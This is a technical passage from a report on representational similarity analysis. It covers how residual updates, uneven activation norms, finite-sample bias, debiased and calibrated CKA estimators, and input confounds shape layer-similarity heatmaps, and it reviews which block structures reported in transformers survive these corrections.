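To find out why, the researchers recalculated the reference with each model's measured update sizes but kept the updates uncorrelated. Converting their scores back into average CKA gives:

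| Model | Equal-size, uncorrelated updates | Measured sizes, uncorrelated updates | Actual map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Using the real update sizes makes the predicted map darker in every model here except Mistral-7B, as expected if later updates are larger. The actual maps are brighter because the updates of different layers resemble one another. When the researchers also included the measured similarity between updates, the predicted maps became brighter than the real ones. They conclude that correlated updates explain most of the extra similarity.

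This result and the weak correlation that Liu and colleagues found between neighbouring updates can both hold. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between two updates to the same token, while CKA measures how similarly two layers' updates arrange the examples. Two updates can be orthogonal for every token and still have a CKA of 1.

Training is not necessary for a bright map either. Copies of OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had average CKA values of about 0.87 and 0.90, so learned stages can't explain why their maps are bright.

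Gahtan and colleagues tested the role of the residual stream in a 12-layer model trained to predict Shakespeare character by character. Before adding each output, they multiplied the stream by a factor γ, so less of its earlier content carried over.

| γ | Average CKA | Update size relative to stream | Outcome of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.32 | Learned, then overfitted |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.82 | Learned |
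| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | Failed |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.25 | Failed |

The two failed settings did no better than guessing from character frequencies. Carrying less content over made the layers less similar only at levels where the model stopped working. With γ at 0.75, the relative update size more than doubled while the average similarity barely changed, so update size alone doesn't determine the heatmap. The experiment used a very small model and two or three random seeds per setting, so the results may not hold for large models.

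### When some examples grow faster than others

So far we have assumed that activation norms grow at the same rate for all examples. If some examples' norms grow faster, those examples gain weight in linear CKA, as the dominant images did in ResNets.

Suppose that activation norms grow by 10% per layer for 10% of tokens and by 4% for the rest. After 20 layers, the fast-growing tokens have about three times the norm of the others and hold about half the variance. A pair's contribution to the overlap between two layers grows with the fourth power of the norm, so a pair of fast-growing tokens can contribute up to 81 times as much in late layers as a pair of ordinary tokens. The heatmap then mostly reflects how the layers process the fast-growing 10% of tokens.

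The remedy is to divide each example's vector by its own length before centring:

$$\hat{x}_a = \frac{x_a}{\lVert x_a\rVert}.$$

All rows then have length 1, so uneven growth can no longer affect the score. This also brings the representation closer to the input the next layer uses, because the network rescales each token in a similar way, apart from learned gains and, in some models, a centring step.

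Normalising activations won't remove a block caused by a group of examples that share a direction, just as the cosine kernel doesn't in large ResNets. It also has no effect on similarity caused by small updates, because it doesn't change the angle between layers.

Gahtan and colleagues applied a version of this correction. Their rows were averages over the tokens of a passage, and they normalised each token before averaging.

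| Model | Average CKA | Average CKA, tokens normalised | Largest norm of first token relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.5× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.88 | 310× |
| Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 203× |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.44 | 0.78 | 11× |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.74 | 0.91 | 3.5× |

Normalisation made four of these maps brighter, so long vectors had been lowering the measured similarity. In Llama and Mistral, the first token is the obvious cause, because its massive activation is present in some layers and absent from others. It is a less likely cause in Qwen3.5-27B, where a token vector 3.5 times the usual length would have little influence on an average over hundreds of tokens. Other tokens with long vectors may be responsible there. A map can also be very bright without any contribution from uneven norms, as in OLMo-2-7B.

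### Do late layers really change little?

Small relative updates are real, not a measurement error. The next layer receives a rescaled copy of the stream, so if the stream's direction has barely changed, that layer gets nearly the same input as the one before it. *ResiDual* (2023) proved this for layer outputs that are independent and equal in size. A typical coordinate of the normalised input changes by about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its usual size between layer k and the next, which is 20% at layer 25 and 10% at layer 100.

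Many researchers consider this a defect and call it the curse of depth or pre-norm dilution. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) found that deep layers in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models were less effective than expected, and attributed this to pre-normalisation. According to *DepthBench* (2026), pre-normalisation makes very deep networks trainable but does not guarantee that they fully use their later layers.

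Two results suggest that growth is not the whole problem. Sun, Song and their co-authors proposed dividing the normalised input of layer l by √l, which keeps the variance from building up. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested this method and found no improvement on any of its three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports gains from the opposite approach, amplifying what the layers write, which raises the variance of the stream to between 4 and 100 times that of the standard model. It argues that the growing norm encodes a layer's position in the network.

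A small update can also have a large effect if later steps amplify its direction. Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 70B, applying the model's final output step to the stream at every layer and comparing the resulting predictions with its actual ones. The predictions started to converge on the final answer near the middle of the network, at the same depth where the relative updates became small. Skipping a late layer also changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. The logit lens may miss predictions that earlier layers encode in a different form, but the layers that change the stream's direction least clearly affect the output.

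Liu and colleagues suggest why many small, similar steps can be useful. They fitted the losses of about 200 models and found that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They suggest that most layers make similar corrections with different errors, and that these errors partly cancel when the residual stream adds the corrections together. On this account, a bright middle region could be a single stage in which every layer contributes, even though no one layer changes the representation much.

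## What do too few samples and shared inputs add, and what do debiased measures repair?

Dominant directions, massive activations and small updates are real properties of a network's activations, but a heatmap can also look bright because of how researchers measure similarity. With too few examples, the usual estimate of CKA gives high scores even to layers that have nothing in common. Debiased estimators correct this. Layers can also look alike just because they all inherit the similarities among the inputs, which debiased estimators don't correct.

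### Why unrelated layers score highly

Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is an example's dot product with itself, which is its squared length, so it is positive at every layer. The off-diagonal entries are dot products between different examples and can be positive or negative.

Suppose that a layer's activations for n examples are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, in P dimensions. Each diagonal entry is then about P, while the off-diagonal entries scatter around zero with a typical size of √P. A second, unrelated layer of the same kind has an equally large diagonal. In the overlap of the two layers, the n diagonal products add up to about nP², and the off-diagonal products mostly cancel. In the overlap of a layer with itself, the off-diagonal products are squares, so they add another n²P. The score for the unrelated layers is therefore about

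$$\frac{nP^2}{nP^2+n^2P}=\frac{P}{P+n}.$$

All that the two layers have in common is that every example resembles itself.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote a slightly more exact version for layers of widths $P_1$ and $P_2$. It comes from work on the RV coefficient, which is equivalent to linear CKA:

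$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P_1P_2}{\sqrt{\left(P_1^2+(n+1)P_1\right)\left(P_2^2+(n+1)P_2\right)}}.$$

When the widths are equal, this simplifies to P / (P + n + 1). For a width of 4,096, which is common in language models, unrelated layers score about 0.80 with 1,000 examples and 0.29 with 10,000.

| Width of both layers | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
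| 768 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 65,536 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The last row is realistic for image networks, because flattening 64 channels of 32 × 32 activations gives 65,536 dimensions.

These figures assume that the variance spreads evenly over all dimensions, which it rarely does. If the variance is uneven but the examples have similar lengths, the same arithmetic works with the participation ratio, or effective dimension, in place of the width. With 1,000 examples, a layer with 4,096 dimensions but an effective dimension of 50 has a baseline of only about 0.05, so 0.80 is the worst case for that width.

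### A brighter, flatter heatmap

The bias also affects layers that really are similar. Let c be the CKA that two layers would have with unlimited data, and b the baseline for unrelated layers. If both layers have the same effective dimension, the plain estimate is about

$$c+(1-c)\,b.$$

The bias moves every score the same fraction of the way towards 1, so low scores rise more than high ones. For evenly spread variance and a width of 4,096, the formula gives:

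| CKA with unlimited data | Plain estimate, 1,000 examples | Plain estimate, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Suppose a network has two true blocks, with similarities of 0.90 inside them and 0.20 between them. With 1,000 examples, the map would show 0.98 and 0.84. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the two blocks would look almost like one.

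*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that if two representations share a genuine but partial signal and the number of examples stays fixed, plain CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the signal is.

The bias can also produce a false block when effective dimension differs between layers. For unrelated layers, each cell is the geometric mean of the two layers' own baselines. If ten consecutive layers had an effective dimension of 2,000 and all the others had 50, then with 1,000 examples, unrelated layers would score about 0.67 within the group of ten, 0.18 between that group and the rest, and 0.05 elsewhere. The map would show a bright square with sharp edges even though no two layers were related.

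Transformer layers usually all have the same width, so the width formula alone predicts that the bias raises similarity equally for every pair of layers. But their effective dimensions can differ. Layers dominated by one shared direction have a very low effective dimension, so the bias raises their similarity only a little. Too few examples are therefore an unlikely explanation for blocks made of such layers.

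### Removing the diagonal

Song and colleagues (2012) derived an unbiased estimator of HSIC that never compares an example with itself. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, describe it as the version now in use in both deep learning and neuroscience. It starts from the uncentred Gram matrices K and L and sets their diagonals to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. The estimate is then

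$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term is the sum of the products of matching entries. The second is the product of the two tables' grand totals. For the third, each example's row total in one table is multiplied by its row total in the other, and the results are added up. The last two terms replace the usual centring, which introduces bias when n is small. Debiased CKA uses this estimate for all three HSIC values in the CKA formula. The method needs at least four examples.

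Matching diagonals in the Gram matrices can make plain CKA high even when two layers group examples differently. In a case with four examples, every diagonal entry is 10 at both layers. At layer 1, examples 1 and 2 have a dot product of 1, as do examples 3 and 4. At layer 2, the pairs with a dot product of 1 are 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. All other pairs have a dot product of 0. Plain CKA between the layers is still 0.99.

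With the diagonals set to zero, the two tables have no non-zero entries in the same position, so the first term is 0. Each table has a grand total of 4, so the second term is 16 / 6, or 2.67. Every row total is 1, so the third term is 4. The estimate for the two layers is (0 + 2.67 − 4) / 4 = −0.33. When each layer is compared with itself, the first term is 4 and the estimate is 0.67. Debiased CKA is therefore −0.33 / 0.67 = −0.50.

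Negative values allow the similarity between unrelated layers to average zero. There are three ways to divide four examples into two pairs. The grouping that matches layer 1 scores 1 and the other two score −0.50, so a randomly chosen grouping scores 0 on average. Plain CKA would average 0.99. Slightly negative cells in a heatmap are normal and mean that no similarity was detected.

### Working in minibatches

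Storing every layer's activations for thousands of examples takes a lot of memory. Nguyen and colleagues, who studied the blocks in large ResNets, avoided this by processing the examples in small batches. They computed the three debiased HSIC values for each batch, averaged each one over all the batches, and then combined the averages into CKA.

Averaging over batches works because the HSIC estimator is unbiased at any batch size. Averaging the plain estimator over any number of batches would keep the bias of a single batch. With batches of 128 examples and variance spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, unrelated layers would still score about 0.97.

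CKA divides by a square root, so averaging per-batch CKA values gives a different result from averaging the HSIC values first and then computing CKA. Chun and colleagues show that averaging HSIC over independent samples first reduces the bias from this division in inverse proportion to the number of samples.

### Random and shuffled controls

Murphy and colleagues first tested plain and debiased CKA on tables of random numbers, comparing a fixed 1,024-by-1,024 table with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Plain CKA rose with the number of columns. By the approximation above, it should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71. Debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity at any size.

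They then compared two image networks, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, with brain scans (fMRI) of people looking at 720 pictures and magnetic recordings (MEG) of people looking at 1,854. For one control, they replaced the brain data with random numbers. For the other, they shuffled the rows of the brain data, so each picture's activations in the network were paired with the brain's response to a different picture. Shuffling changes only which row of a representation belongs to which example.

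Plain CKA gave high scores in both controls. With the shuffled data, its scores rose through the layers of both networks, much as they did with the rows in the correct order. Scores for the correct order were slightly higher for fMRI and no higher for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero in both controls, slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI data, and zero for the correctly ordered MEG data. Without the controls, the rising plain CKA scores could have been mistaken for evidence that later layers resemble the brain more.

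The rise with shuffled rows also suggests that effective dimension matters more than width. The flattened layers of a ResNet-18 get narrower with depth, so the width formula would predict falling scores. A higher effective dimension in the later layers would explain the rise.

To apply the shuffled control to a heatmap, the researcher takes each pair of layers, shuffles the rows of one representation, and computes CKA as before. Any square that remains comes from the estimator. If a square disappears, it depends on the correct matching of examples, although a few dominant examples may still be responsible for it.

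### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffled control into a correction. They compute the observed score s, shuffle the rows of one representation 200 times and recompute the score each time. They then find a threshold τ that chance alone exceeds at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the score s is 0.90 and the threshold τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.50. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

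In their tests, the results closely matched debiased CKA, as the flattening formula predicts. If the plain estimate is c + (1 − c)b, subtracting b and dividing by 1 − b gives back c. Calibration does almost this, using a threshold slightly above the average baseline. Unlike the estimator of Song and colleagues, it needs no new derivation for each measure, so it also works for measures that have no debiased version. Calibrating linear CKA took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an ordinary graphics card, or about ten seconds for all 496 pairs in a 32-layer model.

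Calibration weakened some of the evidence for a prominent claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the representations of different models become more alike as the models grow. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between a pair's linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure of how many nearest neighbours each example shares across the two models kept a correlation of about 0.85. Its baseline depends on the number of neighbours instead of the width, and is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 examples.

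Selection caused part of the inflation in that comparison. Each score was the maximum over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to produce a high score by chance. Searching a heatmap for its brightest square or sharpest edge is also a form of selection. Gröger and colleagues correct for selection by calibrating the final statistic, which for a heatmap means repeating the whole search on each shuffled map.

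### Recording only some of the units

Song and colleagues' estimator corrects for a limited number of examples but not for a limited number of units. Neuroscientists record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region, and Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too low. The size of the error depends on a factor r for each population:

$$r=\frac{Q}{Q+\gamma-1}.$$

Here γ is the effective dimension of the full representation and Q is the number of recorded units. The estimate is roughly the true CKA multiplied by the geometric mean of the two populations' factors.

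If two perfectly aligned populations each have an effective dimension of 300, and 200 units are recorded from each, debiased CKA would be about 0.40 instead of 1.

The cause is similar to that of the original bias. When the estimator compares a population with itself, it also compares each unit with itself, which inflates the denominator. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out these self-comparisons as well.

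A heatmap may need this correction if it uses only a sample of each layer's units, but not if it uses all of them. With 200 sampled units, the formula multiplies similarities between layers with an effective dimension of 20 by about 0.91, and those between layers with an effective dimension of 300 by 0.40. Sampling units to save memory could therefore make a run of low-dimensional layers stand out as a block.

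The correction can also mislead where it isn't needed. In Gröger and colleagues' synthetic test with a genuine shared signal, Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum while debiased and calibrated CKA were much lower. The noise in that test was independent in every unit, so it would presumably average out in an unlimited population of units. Chun and colleagues' estimator concerns that larger population, while debiased and calibrated CKA concern only the recorded units.

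### Why "debiased" doesn't mean "unbiased"

Even when each HSIC estimate is unbiased, the CKA estimate computed from them is biased, because dividing and taking square roots don't preserve averages. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. Researchers can reduce the bias but not eliminate it, and reducing it often increases random variation.

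They study a distance that avoids the division. In the notation used earlier for HSIC, the squared centered kernel distance, or CKD, is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=h_{KK}+h_{LL}-2h_{KL}.$$

The squared distance is computed by only adding and subtracting HSIC values, so unbiased estimates of those values give an unbiased estimate of the squared distance. Xiong and colleagues also prove that the estimate's error shrinks as the numbers of examples and units grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are.

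CKD is less suited to heatmaps in one respect, because it depends on the size of the activations. In the three-example case at the start of the report, the HSIC values were 10, 90 and 18, so the squared distance is 10 + 90 − 36 = 64, apart from a constant factor for width. Multiplying the second layer's activations by 10 raises the squared distance to 896,410, while CKA remains 0.60. In a transformer whose norms grow with depth, a CKD map would show much of that growth. Rescaling all layers to the same size first would bring back the division used in CKA, and the squared distance would become 2 − 2 × CKA.

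Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is generally better than other measures. Their proof is also no reason to abandon debiased CKA for a typical heatmap, because Chun and colleagues found that the bias left by the division was much smaller than the bias from sampling units.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

More examples don't help when the similarity comes from the inputs. Two nearly identical pictures usually produce similar activations in the first layers of any image network, trained or not. The Gram matrices of different layers, or of different networks, can then match because they all resemble the Gram matrix of the raw pictures.

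Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed removing this shared part by regression. Let $K^0$ be the Gram matrix of the inputs. For each layer's Gram matrix K, they find the multiple of $K^0$ that fits it best and subtract it:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0.$$

The result may have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix can have, so they remove them and rescale what is left. They then compute CKA from the corrected tables.

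To demonstrate the problem, they made two random networks by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every parameter of a trained ResNet-18. They compared the first layers of these two networks, and then the first layers of the trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10.

| First layers compared | CKA | CKA after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained network and its further-trained copy | 0.95 | 0.72 |

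Before the correction, the random networks looked more alike than the related trained ones. Afterwards the order was as expected.

These scores come from 20 pictures and the plain HSIC estimator, so some of the 0.99 may be finite-sample bias. With 20 pictures, even an effective dimension of 100 gives unrelated layers a baseline of about 0.83. Subtracting a multiple of the inputs' Gram matrix would also remove part of that bias, because the matrix has a large diagonal. The demonstration doesn't separate finite-sample bias from the effect of shared inputs.

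Cui and colleagues ran a larger test on the full CIFAR-10 test set. They compared an ImageNet-trained ResNet with each of 50 CIFAR-trained ones and counted how many pairs were clearly more similar than random networks were to each other. They made the random networks by either adding noise to the weights or shuffling them. In the fourth of eight groups of layers, plain CKA identified 0% of the trained pairs against the networks with added noise and 28% against the shuffled ones. The corrected version identified all of them in both cases. From the fifth group onwards, both versions identified almost none.

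The correction should matter most for the early layers of a heatmap. If all the Gram matrices are centred and no eigenvalues need removing, the corrected score for two layers is

$$\frac{c_{12}-c_{10}\,c_{20}}{\sqrt{(1-c_{10}^2)(1-c_{20}^2)}},$$

where $c_{12}$ is the CKA between the layers and $c_{10}$ and $c_{20}$ are their CKA values with the input. Two layers with a CKA of 0.95 would change as follows:

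| CKA of each layer with the input | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 |

Whether inherited similarity is an error depends on the question. When researchers compare two networks, it can hide differences in what they learned. Within one network, it correctly shows that the early layers have largely preserved the arrangement of the inputs, which may be worth knowing. But a block of such layers is weak evidence of a learned stage, since a random network could show a similar block. Adding the raw input to the heatmap as an extra row is a simple way to recognise inherited similarity.

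### An objection to the regression

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, point out a problem that the regression cannot generally fix. They consider inputs with a symmetry, such as points on a circle, and four artificial neurons that each respond to half of the circle. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle produces a new code that still perfectly determines the position of every point, but it changes the dot products between the neurons' responses. For four test points, CKA between two such codes can be as low as 0.82.

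The regression doesn't help because the inputs' Gram matrix is equally related to both codes. The regression therefore subtracts the same table from each and leaves their difference unchanged.

They found the same effect in 1,000 small networks trained to reproduce rotated versions of one handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell sharply as the difference in their preferred rotations grew (correlation −0.91), although a network's preferred rotation had no clear effect on how well it reproduced the images.

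Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth accept that the regression can help when two representations look alike because of their inputs. They object only to the opposite error, in which equally useful representations look different. That error could darken part of a heatmap and break up a block, but it wouldn't create a bright square.

### Dominant directions survive debiasing

Debiasing doesn't change the weight that CKA gives to large components. Nguyen and colleagues used the debiased estimator and still found the blocks that dominant images create in large ResNets.

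Debiasing corrects for a single dominant example much better than for many that share a direction. A lone outlier has most of its influence through one diagonal entry of the Gram matrix, its dot product with itself, which debiasing deletes. In the earlier case of 10,000 examples, where one was 100 times as long as the others, plain CKA was about 0.99 for otherwise unrelated layers, but debiased CKA would be close to zero. If 100 dominant examples share a direction, they produce 10,000 large entries, only 100 of which are on the diagonal, so debiasing removes 1% of their influence.

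The same reasoning applies to the massive activations of first tokens. Debiasing removes most of the first token's direct effect if the rows come from a single text. With 100 texts, the 100 first tokens have nearly the same vector and almost all of their effect remains, so researchers still need to exclude those tokens or standardise the dimensions.

Ordinary shuffling has the same limitation. It separates the first tokens at one layer from those at the other, so the shuffled scores are low and the observed score looks far above chance. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data, such as many tokens from the same text, requires restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. One such shuffle would exchange whole texts of equal length, so first tokens would still line up with first tokens, and likewise at every other position. If a block stayed almost as bright after this shuffle, it would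 depend on the tokens' positions and hardly at all on the texts' content.

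## Which blocks have been reported in transformers, and which survive correction?

Several studies report blocks in transformers, but most used plain CKA on uncorrected activations. Debiasing, leaving out first tokens and normalising vectors each remove a different distortion, so a block would be most convincing if it remained after all three corrections. No published heatmap seems to have passed that test. The best-supported blocks come from models fine-tuned on a single task, where the results of a separate experiment match the heatmap. In general-purpose language models, different measures often divide the same network differently or show only a smooth band.

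### Early reports

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, studied RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, three relatives of BERT. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of twelve language tasks and computed CKA between its layers. Each row of the matrices they compared was the vector for one text's opening marker, which the model uses to give its answer.

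Before fine-tuning, ALBERT's heatmap showed a band. After fine-tuning on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it showed two blocks, roughly the first 10 layers and the last 14. Almost every fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT model had this two-block pattern. ELECTRA mostly did not, although a few tasks produced faint blocks.

The ALBERT plots share one colour scale, so colouring didn't cause the change from band to blocks. Using too few examples can't explain both squares either, because similarity inflated enough to brighten both would also brighten the area between them.

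Phang and his co-authors also tested what the later layers contribute by feeding an intermediate layer's output straight to the part of the model that gives the answer. For RoBERTa on a task that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative, dropping the top four of its 12 layers this way lowered performance only from 96.1 to 95.5. ELECTRA, which lacked clear blocks, did extremely poorly after losing almost any number of layers. CKA ignores rotations, so it can't show whether an earlier layer already stores the answer in the directions the answering step uses. This test can, because the answering step has fixed weights and works only if those directions match.

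A single principal component may still account for most of the late block. A model fine-tuned on a yes-or-no task would plausibly arrange its texts along one direction, from yes to no. If that direction held half the variance in every late layer, CKA could be close to 1 even if the layers shared nothing else. This could also explain why two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds had similar late layers. Phang and colleagues attribute that similarity to the pretrained weights both runs started from, but both runs were also trained on the same labels. Recomputing the map without the first principal component would show how much else the late layers share.

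An early study, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), compared vision transformers with ResNets using a debiased estimator and found no blocks in the transformers. The ResNets' maps divided into lower and higher stages, while the transformers' maps were much more uniform. The transformers' maps did show a fine grid, probably because the study recorded activations inside each layer as well as at its output.

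They then trained vision transformers without the shortcut connections in one chosen layer. The layers before it had little similarity to the layers after it, so the heatmap split there. Accuracy fell by 4% when the chosen layer was in the middle of the network. This experiment is unusual because the researchers decided where the edge would be. It shows that an edge can appear where a network stops copying its earlier representation forward, whether or not a different kind of computation begins there.

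A real change can also occur without an obvious edge in the heatmap. In the first half of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the class token (used for the final answer) passed mostly through the shortcuts, while the layers made large changes to the image patches. In the second half, this reversed. Raghu and colleagues call this reversal a phase transition, yet they describe the heatmaps of such models as uniform.

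### Blocks in language models

*CRaSh* (2023) reported clusters of similar neighbouring layers in the language model OPT-1.3B. Ding and colleagues later found blocks in the middle layers of the larger LLaMA2-7B and two similar models. Both papers took the similarity as a sign of redundancy. The LLaMA2-7B block lies where that model has massive activations, so that measurement is an obvious one to repeat without the first token and full stops.

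*Surfing the Activation Wave* applies its boundary score to two models. The score peaks where neighbouring rows of the heatmap differ most. In Qwen3-4B, the paper finds several edges and two large compartments in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity is much the same everywhere except in the first and last layers.

To make these maps, the researchers took 200 chatbot conversations and kept the 30% of positions where the model was least certain about the next token. They cut these into chunks of 32 tokens and averaged over chunks and conversations, which left 32 rows per layer. Plain CKA is badly inflated with so few rows. Unrelated layers with 4,096 dimensions and evenly spread variance would score about 0.99, and even those with an effective dimension of 50 would score 0.60. A nearly uniform map like Llama's could therefore come largely from the estimator.

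The averaging also makes the maps sensitive to first tokens. Differences between ordinary tokens mostly cancel in an average over many conversations, but the first tokens' vectors are nearly identical and all fall in the same row. If each conversation contributed ten chunks and a first token had 100 times the ordinary norm, it would add 10 times the ordinary norm to that row's average. It may be that the filter happens to prevent this, because conversations usually open with fixed formatting markers. These make the second token easy to predict, and the filter would then drop the first position.

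In masked diffusion models, *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* found two blocks in a 12-layer model, while *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a band in the 32-layer LLaDA-8B. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers in LLaDA averaged 0.93, but the representation changed much more between the input embeddings and the first layer. The curve of neighbouring similarities had much the same shape on three sets of problems, and in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The LLaDA paper describes the layers as making small corrections to a developing answer, which does not require dividing them into stages.

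*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a lens, a tool that gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer. It computes CKA on these directions instead of on activations, with one row per vocabulary token. This step uses no text, so there is no first token to produce a huge row. A bright block then suggests that several layers organise the vocabulary in a similar way. To mark out a middle region in its five models, the paper uses the block and also checks how stable the lens's top token is across positions, how the effective dimension changes, and where the lens's readings start to match the model's next prediction. The region's depth varies between models.

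*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* also looks for a run of layers. It computes CKA maps for a base model and a version trained to reason, then summarises which other layers each layer resembles in a single coordinate. It selects the run of layers whose coordinates moved most during training, rather than a bright square in the map. Copying these layers' weights from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 3.2, 4.2 and 5.1 percentage points. Copying the same number of layers from outside this run lowered average accuracy.

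This is good evidence that the selected layers matter for reasoning, but not that blocks do, because the layers did not become a brighter block on the heatmap. In OLMo 3 7B, where the researchers followed training step by step, similarity within the selected layers rose early and then fell below its starting level.

### Which corrections did these studies make?

The table covers the studies that computed CKA on activations. "No" means that the paper's account of its CKA calculation doesn't include the step.

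| Study | Rows | Centred | Debiased | Standardised dimensions | Excluded first tokens | Normalised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | Opening marker of each text | Yes | Main text doesn't say | No | Not applicable | No |
| Raghu and colleagues | Images | Yes | Yes | No | No | At some recording sites |
| Ding and colleagues | Samples | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sakajo and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
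| *Surfing the Activation Wave* | 32 averages over tokens | Yes | No | No | Only if the filter dropped them | No |
| *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Selected tokens | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* | All tokens except padding | Yes | No | No | No | At some recording sites |

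Every study centred its data, since centring is part of CKA. Two definitely debiased. None standardised the dimensions, and none deliberately excluded first tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues made the clearest before-and-after comparison of heatmaps, using image networks. When they removed the dominant images, the large blocks disappeared under every kernel they tried. No equivalent pair of maps has been found for a transformer. The closest result is Gahtan and colleagues' comparison of average CKA with and without normalised tokens. Normalising did not darken any of the five maps shown earlier, but an average can't show whether the edges of a block moved or disappeared.

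### One model, several maps

*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) compared five measures on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two are cosine similarity and debiased CKA. The other three use a tree for each layer that links each token to the most similar earlier token. One of these, Edge-Edit, counts how many links differ between the trees of two layers.

Edge-Edit maps showed distinct groups of layers along the diagonal, which the researchers call islands. They note that a nearest-neighbour measure from other work shows the same pattern. The islands were similar in small and large models of the same family but differed somewhat between families. CKA gave different patterns in Llama and Qwen.

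Llama 3.1 8B now has results from several sources:

| Measure | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Plain CKA, 32 averaged rows (*Surfing the Activation Wave*, instruction-tuned version) | Similar throughout, except the first and last layers |
| CKA on passage averages (Gahtan and colleagues) | Average of 0.68, or 0.88 with normalised tokens |
| Edge-Edit on one prompt (Sakajo and colleagues) | Three groups: embeddings to layer 3, layers 4–17, layers 18–32 |

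These results don't necessarily contradict one another. CKA depends mostly on the large-scale arrangement of the tokens, while Edge-Edit depends on which earlier token is nearest to each token. If two earlier tokens are almost equally close, a tiny movement can switch the link from one to the other, so Edge-Edit can show a sharp change between layers that are nearly identical by CKA. A token with a very large vector has much less influence on Edge-Edit than on CKA, because it affects only the links that involve it.

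The layers that appear to change the representation least also depend on the measure. For each measure, the researchers removed about 10% of the layers, choosing those most similar to the preceding layer. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, they removed layers 15–17 using cosine similarity, layers 14–16 using Edge-Edit, and layers 4, 25 and 27 using debiased CKA.

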